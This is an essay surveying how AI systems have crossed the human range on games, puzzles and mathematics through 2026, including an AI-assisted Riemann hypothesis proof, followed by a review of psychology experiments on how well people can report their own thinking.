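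The record broadly supports the first claim, provided the claim isn't taken to predict the order or timing of machine progress. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) writes that machines matched people at arithmetic in 1642, backgammon in 1979, chess in 1997, a standard image-recognition test in 2015 and the board game Go in 2016. He knew of no well-known game at which computers could not reliably beat the best players. But how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to when machines will manage it. A toddler can recognise a dog and most adults can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, yet machines mastered arithmetic more than 370 years before they could label photographs.

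### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky has argued that AI should cross the human range quickly once it reaches it. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* he draws a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, with a long empty stretch to their right. He says the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny in terms of brain design, and looks enormous to us because we deal only with people. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the brilliant one. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

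Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) explains what the diagram implies for forecasts. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. People would then have almost no time to adjust to machines about as clever as themselves.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this prediction with the history of machines at particular tasks.

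| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 1300 | 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | A respectable amateur's challenger (1952) | Beating the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Close to the top professionals | About 25 years for most of the range |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level | Beating the champion Ken Jennings (2011) | Two or three years |

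Elo ratings measure chess players by their results against each other. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners start at around 800, so the programs were already past the bottom of the range at 1300, and from there they gained fewer than 40 points a year. (The chess figure comes from a graph whose author apparently drew it before 1993, so its last few years were a forecast. AI Impacts judges that forecast roughly correct.)

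Go programs took about two decades to cross the human range, but a professional player would have noticed only the last six months of that progress. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

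These cases refute the idea that AI crosses the human range quickly in every field. But the sample is narrow, because most of the cases are board games and each program could do only one thing.

### Why the crossings took decades

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw this evidence. He tried several ways to reconcile the two, including one suggested by AI Impacts. Every generation carries new harmful mutations, so people differ in how many small faults their brains have. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Differences between people may therefore be very weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. Alexander accepted this point, but it didn't resolve his puzzle, because the step from mouse to person still looked far bigger than the step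 from person to Einstein.

Alexander also considered whether brains are badly suited to chess. A girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft could build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it would be very slow however fast the computer was. A poor chess player may be using a powerful brain in the same roundabout way, and playing almost as badly as anything can. In that case, programs would start near the bottom of the human range and have to cross all of it. But he saw a problem with this explanation, because brains evolved to recognise objects and move among them, and yet the self-driving cars of 2017 seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

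A machine's overall performance may fall within the human range because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than any driver and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or an animal running into the road. Alexander thought this was true but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often.

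He thought the best explanation was that the human range really is wide. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached the chimpanzee's level in five years would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach Einstein's. Less comfortingly, he also pointed out that if evolution raised intelligence that much in the short time since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

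A reader of the essay had a simpler explanation for chess. The older programs searched through possible sequences of moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so without shortcuts, looking one move further ahead takes 35 times as much computation, or about five doublings of computing power. Exponential improvements in hardware therefore produced only a steady increase in how many moves ahead the programs could look. If that is right, the forty years reflect how much computation one method needed at least as much as the width of the human range, and a better method could have crossed that range sooner. AlphaGo's jump fits this explanation, because AlphaGo used learned judgement to ignore most possible moves.

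Yudkowsky and AI Impacts disagree partly because they measured the gap differently. Yudkowsky used differences in brain design, while AI Impacts used performance and years of engineering. Both could be right, because a small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. Runners, for example, have almost identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. How long engineers take to produce such a difference in performance depends on whether they have to do it the same way.

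### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

Recent general-purpose models have improved much faster than the chess programs did. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games, played on a grid of coloured squares, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve every game. In March 2026 the best model tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

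The score depends on efficiency. If a person needs *h* moves to complete a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)², so taking twice as many moves earns only 25 per cent. Later levels also count for more. Even so, a model that solved only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7 per cent, so the March models were making almost no progress. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

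The difference between those two scores shows that a result depends on the setup as well as the model. The foundation had found a larger difference in the spring. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero unaided and 97.1 per cent with supporting software that researchers had developed using other games from the public set. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software.

AI performance in mathematics improved almost as quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem in it that no AI had solved.

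Eight and fourteen months are far shorter than forty years, so the slow pace of the board-game era was not a general law. The results don't quite confirm the diagram that puts Einstein next to the village idiot, because neither test covers the whole human range. Most people would score zero on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the climb from 5 to 97.6 per cent took place entirely within the range of expert performance. On ARC-AGI-3, the models started below anyone who could play the games.

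### A problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years

If human failure marked a limit on what machines can do, the Riemann hypothesis would have been a likely example. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove it, and few expected a proof soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anybody would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

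On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran it through several independent checkers and certified the next day that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had to certify the statement because a checker can confirm that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis.

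Alpöge did much of the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives his account of it. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument needs a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

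The proof shows what a very strong mathematician and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the same route alone or that Alpöge would have finished without Claude. OpenAI had also announced in October that one of its models had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems solved since September.

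Unaided humans may also have been able to prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. If the proof is correct, the 167 years of failure were evidence only of how long people needed to find one, not of a limit on human ability.

A record of failure shows that the methods people tried were not enough. Showing that a task is impossible takes an argument about the task itself. Mathematicians have proved that no method can trisect every angle with only a ruler and compass, so no machine will ever do that, but they never had a proof that the Riemann hypothesis can't be settled.

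### How imitation can exceed its source

Language models begin by learning to predict what people write, but this doesn't necessarily limit them to the level of the best of those people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, leaving out every player above a certain rating. The training data contained only the text of the games, not the rules. Both the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and those trained on players rated up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500.

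This happened only when the network chose the move it considered most probable. If it picks moves at random in proportion to their probability, it repeats its teachers' mistakes as often as they made them, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. Always choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes and a sound move usually gets more. The benefit came mostly from large improvements in a small number of positions.

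A group can vote for the right answer even when most of its members are wrong. If 100 people vote on the capital of a country, and 20 know it while the other 80 guess, spreading their votes evenly over 40 other cities, then the right city gets 20 votes and each wrong one gets two. But if those 80 people all share the same misconception, the wrong city wins by 80 votes to 20.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a similar experiment on a language model, using invented facts that it could not have seen in earlier training. They trained the model on text written by 100 simulated experts, each right about 20 per cent of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. The model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. When it drew its answers at random in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

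A model can outperform the people it learned from by averaging out their errors, but only if those errors are independent. The chess network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because better players' moves vary less, leaving fewer differences to average out.

Averaging and specialisation are two of the five mechanisms that Cunningham describes. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, though no single person is both. For the same reason, it will repeat astrologers' claims about astrology. A model can also combine facts. If one author mentions the town where a composer was born, and another mentions the river that runs through it, a model that has learned from both may be able to name the river by the composer's birthplace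 when neither author could.

His remaining mechanisms could take a model further beyond the people it learned from. In one hypothetical example, a model that starts with different assumptions about which patterns are likely might find a cycle in old astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. In 2023 he knew of no clear real example. Models can also use knowledge that people have but can't put into practice. Most people, for instance, can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's judgements of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The comparison is inexact because the human writers may have had a slightly different aim.

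Zhang and colleagues warn that their result gives no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. A vote among people who can't prove the Riemann hypothesis won't produce a proof of it. Producing one requires something other than human opinion to separate good attempts from bad ones. In games the final score does this, so programs can improve by playing against themselves, without any human example. In mathematics a proof checker can do it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that even if a model proposes thousands of flawed arguments, the checker will accept only valid ones.

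### Which humans a machine has to beat

"Human level" can mean several things, and a machine may have reached one of them without the others. Suppose three people guess the height of a 20-metre tree, and their guesses are 15, 18 and 27 metres. Their average error is 4.7 metres, the best guess is off by 2 metres, and the average of the three guesses is exactly right. A machine that is off by 3 metres is more accurate than the typical person, but less accurate than the best guesser and much less accurate than the group's average guess.

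Cunningham added a stricter standard for tests with many questions, in which the machine has to compete on each question with whoever did best on it. No individual could meet this standard. Cunningham thought imitation could easily meet the looser standards by averaging and by combining specialists, but that the strictest would require one of the other mechanisms.

The choice changes how one reads the published scores. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of visual puzzles that its designers describe as fully solvable by humans. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, which is higher than a typical participant but lower than the human panel as a whole.

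The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is also higher than a typical member of the public would score. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept the game if at least two finished it. They based each level's baseline on a performer from around the middle of those who completed it, such as the third-best of four or five, so people who got stuck didn't affect it. A score of 100 per cent therefore means roughly matching a typical person among those who could complete the levels, and the claim that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that most humans can.

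### Uneven abilities and selected contests

Each of these records also covers a single kind of task. Someone who can prove a deep theorem can probably also organise a wedding, because people tend to share a background of everyday competence. Machines may lack it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models do best where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and an exact way of checking answers, as they do in mathematics and programming. On this view, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence about what AI will do in other fields with clear right answers, but much weaker evidence about diplomacy. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games with no instructions suggest that the gap between these kinds of field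 is shrinking, though a game still signals when a level is complete.

The list of contests is selective because, as another reader of Alexander's essay remarked, people compare humans with computers only where either could win. Nobody holds a match between an accountant and a spreadsheet, and in 2017 nobody would have held one between a computer and a politician at winning over a room of people. A history of close contests will therefore make machines seem to spend longer in the human range than they do.

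### Scoring work that no human can judge

Machine performance gets harder to measure as it approaches the top of the human range. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This method would have worked well for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the best programs were finding winning moves that grandmasters would have marked as mistakes. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other, and the results rank them without human judgment.

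Many tests cannot fully measure performance above the human level. If people supplied the answer key, a machine loses a mark for correctly detecting something they missed. Some tests also cap the score. ARC-AGI-3 gives no extra credit once a machine is 15 per cent more efficient than the human baseline on a level, so a system that needed half as many moves as the baseline would score no higher on that level than one that just reached the cap. Designers can avoid relying on human judgement when they have another source for the correct answer. Cunningham suggests deliberately photographing dogs and then blurring the pictures, so that the tester knows there is a dog even when nobody can see it.

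When a computer checks a proof, mathematicians may be sure that it is right before they can say whether its ideas are deep or will be useful elsewhere. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, although a machine had confirmed it (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

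Medicine has no proof checker. Manheim describes an AI that finds a cancer on a scan that no radiologist can see. The test would count this as a false alarm unless someone checked a year later which patients had fallen ill. Treatments are even harder to evaluate, because if an AI recommended a drug that doctors believed would harm a patient, they would refuse to prescribe it and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

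## Experiments on what people can report about their own thinking

Performance records let us compare the results people and machines produce, but not how they produce them. For that we need an account of how people think, and the obvious way to get one is to ask them. Psychologists have been testing the accuracy of people's answers since at least 1931, and they still disagree about how much people know about their own thinking.

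Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of report as one. Suppose a manager hires one of two applicants. She can report the *contents* of her thoughts, such as a mental picture of the applicant she hired calming an angry customer, and to do so she only has to say what was on her mind. She can give a *reason* for her choice, such as that applicant's longer experience. This is a claim about cause and effect, because it implies that less experience would have hurt the applicant's chances. She can also describe the *process* that produced the choice, perhaps that she compared the two on each requirement and picked the one who was better on more of them. The process includes every step between reading the applications and deciding, and many of those steps may never have come to mind.

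A correct report doesn't have to come from introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few would say you have introspected if you learn that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror. The manager might similarly work out her reason by noticing whom she has hired in the past.

### The stockings and the two cords

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's reports about their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

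Their most famous experiment came about by accident, while they were testing whether smell affects how shoppers judge clothes. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of people chose each pair, according to figures that Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, take from a later report of the study. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people gave reasons such as the knit, weave or sheerness. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad.

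The experiment tests the reasons shoppers gave for their choices. A shopper who said that one pair looked finer may have reported accurately how it looked to her, but since the pairs were identical, she was wrong if she thought she had picked the better-made one. It is less clear how many shoppers were wrong to deny the effect of position. If position had no effect, each pair should have attracted about 25 per cent of the choices. To produce the actual shares, position must have changed the choices of at least 21 per cent of the shoppers, or about 11 of the 52, so the other 41 may have been right that it didn't affect them.

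Researchers also don't know why position matters. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that it often depends on which hand people use. In an earlier experiment they describe, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick items off shelves with the other. Those using their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63 per cent from the leftmost. Other studies have found that shoppers prefer the middle, or prefer the right only when hurried. *The Role of the Position Effect in Theory and Simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found the bias in only one spatial arrangement. So the stocking study gives decent evidence that some shoppers missed an influence on their choice, but it can't show that they misdescribed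 how they chose, because nobody has established how they did.

In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most never thought unaided of the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. They then typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

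Maier then asked people how the idea had come to them. A typical answer was "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Even these reports are doubtful. Maier had first given some people another hint by twirling a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

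The professor may well have pictured monkeys, so his report of what he was thinking could be accurate, but he couldn't say what had produced the picture. Nisbett and Wilson don't say how many people took part in Maier's experiment, and it used a single spatial puzzle, which may be unusually hard to put into words.

In Nisbett and Wilson's own small studies, people missed real influences on their thinking and reported influences that had no effect. In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make "Tide" come to mind when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the intended answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost all the students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. In another study, 152 students read a passage from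 John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86 per cent said the description increased the passage's emotional impact, but students whose version left it out reported the same impact.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better, since most of the influences they had expected to matter had no effect.

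### Explanations that anyone could have given

If people don't observe the causes of their choices, Nisbett and Wilson propose, their fluent explanations come from beliefs, mostly shared across a culture, about what usually causes what. A man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was at this one.

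Under this theory, people should still be right whenever the true cause is obvious. But in those cases, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should be right just as often.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed on five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

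| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers and outsiders knew equally well what had affected the readers' ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that academic success should count. On the other three qualities, they made much the same mistakes. The correlations are imprecise because each compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. A result of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The close agreement between readers and outsiders on all four ratings is harder to attribute to chance.

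Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and knows her emotions and plans better than an observer does. But they thought people mistake this knowledge of mental contents for knowledge of mental processes. For example, one acquaintance, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That thought was a real step, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

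### Explaining a choice that somebody else made

Experimenters can more easily catch someone inventing a reason when they control the real one. Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half sees what lies on the opposite side of the point the person is looking at, and in most people the left half controls speech. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

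The speaking half of his brain had seen his left hand point to a shovel but had not seen the snow, yet he gave a sensible reason without any sign of guessing. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation *confabulation*. The case shows that a human brain can produce a confident reason for an action without having the information that caused it. It doesn't show how often this happens in an intact brain, where the two halves normally share information.

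Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, at Lund University in Sweden, devised a test for people with intact brains. They showed each participant two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some of these trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. In their first study, published in 2005, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* notes that researchers have since extended the finding to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

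Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) examined how people explain their choices in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Eighty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair, and gave reasons for six of their choices. In three of the six, the experimenters had swapped the photographs, so that participants were explaining a face they had rejected. After excluding the swaps that people noticed and some faulty recordings, the experimenters had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. One participant holding the wrong photograph said that the woman looked kind and reminded her of a good friend.

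The researchers expected explanations of swapped choices to be vaguer, less certain and less warm. They counted hedging words, pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives, among other features. Short explanations, which averaged 20 words, did not differ on any measure. In the longer ones, which averaged 97 words, people who had received the face they chose used slightly more nouns (8.9 per cent of words, against 7.8) and more positive adjectives (4.7 per cent, against 3.7). These differences may not be real, because with almost fifty comparisons, two or three would pass the usual statistical test by chance. They did not appear in the 2005 material either, but that material was comparable only to the short explanations, so their absence is weak evidence.

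Even if invented reasons sound exactly like reported ones, that doesn't establish that people are inventing both, though Johansson and colleagues take that possibility seriously. Someone who says "I like her big eyes" while looking at a photograph may be describing it, and a person with a true reason would use the same words. Choice blindness also depends on memory. A participant who has forgotten which of two similar faces she picked four seconds into a long session might still have known her reasons when she chose.

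A later experiment, published in 2013 by the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, supports that interpretation. They repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. For those choices, participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps. People evidently retain, or can recover, much more about a choice than they use when simply asked why they made it.

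### What the critics said

In a major reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong, because a mistaken report would count as evidence that people lack access to their own processes and a correct one as a lucky use of common knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson did propose testing whether people outperform observers. But they also said that people might do so by knowing private contents, such as what they had been paying attention to, so they could explain away even that result.

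Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible to find by introspection. Each shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings, and the effect of position can be seen only by comparing the choices of many shoppers. Similarly, a doctor needs a group of patients to learn that a drug raises the risk of headaches by 5 per cent, and we wouldn't say that a patient who can't detect this is unaware of her headaches. Smith and Miller added that Nisbett and Wilson never define the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and that several of their studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. They recommended that researchers study when people have access to their mental processes rather than whether they do.

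The participants may also have picked up on what the experimenters seemed to want. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data can't rule this out, and that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively. Nisbett and Wilson had partly conceded the first point, writing that someone might deny the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that a reader asked about the messy crib might assume it was supposed to matter.

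In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologist Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, argued that people can report whatever information they are attending to at the moment. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 aloud might say "four times 36 is 144, twenty times 36 is 720, so 864". She doesn't need a theory of mental arithmetic to say this, because she is only voicing each number as it comes to mind. If someone asks her the next day why she did it that way, she may have forgotten, and will then have to infer an answer from the kind of general beliefs that Nisbett and Wilson describe. On this account, Nisbett and Wilson's participants did badly because they were asked afterwards for causes, when they had never attended to the information that would have answered the question.

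Thinking aloud would be of little use as a research method if it changed people's thinking. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they performed. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better, which suggests that explaining thoughts is a different activity from reporting them.

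Thinking aloud reveals the sequence of a person's conscious thoughts well enough that Simon and others could build computer programs from the transcripts. It doesn't reveal the steps between those thoughts. The woman who says "four times 36 is 144" can't say how her brain supplied "four times six is 24", and someone who never consciously noticed Maier's swinging cord wouldn't mention it while thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon accepted this limit, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had not tested people who were carefully attending to their own thinking as it happened.

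*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection by defining it more narrowly. It argues that sceptics who cite the stocking case make two mistakes. They ask people about the causes of a decision process when they should ask about the process itself, and they treat reasoning and remembering as introspection. A shopper who wrongly says she chose the stockings for their weave has inferred a cause incorrectly. Nobody asked her to observe herself deciding, so the study can't show that she would have been bad at it.

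That is a fair reading of the experiment, but it defends introspection by excluding much of what people ordinarily use it for. For example, a chess player might say that she found a move by intuition, and that a machine without intuition could not have found it. She is making a claim about causes after the event, and such claims need other support even if introspection in the narrow sense is reliable.

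### Checking reports against 100 choices

Newer methods let researchers estimate how an individual makes choices and compare that with the person's own account of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using five studies with 1,144 people chosen to match the United States population by age, race and gender.

Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The standard model of such a choice gives each feature a weight *w*, scores each option on the feature from 0 to 1, and adds up the results:

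value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉.

Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.575, so she takes the first. Someone who weighted the two features equally would take the second. A computer can therefore estimate a person's weights from 100 choices. It can also detect three common shortcuts: deciding on a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that matters, and noting only which option is better on each feature, not by how much.

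Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature and which shortcuts they had used. The weights are reasons, in the sense of what influenced the choices, and the shortcuts are part of the process of choosing.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
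| The same, leaving out people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their reasons well and the process less well, though they still identified the right method more often than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing. When Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts' average prediction for the method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

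The other two studies addressed Nisbett and Wilson's main argument, that an observer would do just as well. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices one participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Although the observers earned bonuses for accuracy and the original participants had not, the observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. The participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than the observers to identify the method correctly.

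Participants therefore knew something that a motivated stranger did not infer from their choices. This knowledge may have come from introspection, or from what they already knew about themselves, such as a lifelong dislike of small flats. Morris and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their participant in age and background did no better than other observers. They accept that neither result settles the question.

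Individuals' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is presumably noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine weights. The method people used, how well the model fitted them and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. People who reported more insight into themselves on questionnaires were no more accurate than those who reported less.

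These results contradict the strong claim that people know no more about their choices than an observer does, but not the finding that people miss odd influences. All nine features were visible in a table and were sensible reasons to want a home, and Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under those conditions. The studies did not test whether people notice the effect of something like position. Morris and colleagues suggest testing such influences next, using subtle visual cues known to shift people's choices. They also think people are unlikely to have access to finer details, such as exactly how the brain accumulates evidence until it settles on an option.

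### Minds without pictures or voices

Someone who reports her own thinking accurately may still be wrong about how other people think. In the studies of homes and films, only 40 per cent of people used the standard method of weighing and adding, so a participant who correctly observed herself using it and assumed that everyone did would have been wrong about most of the others.

People differ even in what thinking is like. In 1880 the scientist Francis Galton asked acquaintances to picture their breakfast table and describe how clear the image was. Some said that "mental imagery" was a figure of speech and thought him fanciful for taking it literally. Others said they saw the table as vividly as if it were in front of them, and were surprised that anybody could doubt it. Galton concluded that scientists in particular lack imagery. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins reexamined his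 figures in 2006 and found that they don't support this, but his evidence that people differ widely has held up.

The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named the lifelong absence of mental pictures *aphantasia* in 2015. Estimates of how common it is range from about 1 to 4 per cent, depending on whether they include people with very faint images. Many of the people Zeman's group described had reached their teens or twenties before discovering that others mean something visual by "the mind's eye". Until then, they had interpreted phrases like "picture this" to fit their own experience.

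People with aphantasia, who report little or no visual imagery, also differ from most people in a bodily response that is hard to fake. Pupils shrink in bright light, and in most people they also shrink somewhat when the person imagines a bright shape rather than a dark one. In 2022, Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such difference in people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to real shapes. This is evidence that people's experiences differ, and not only their descriptions.

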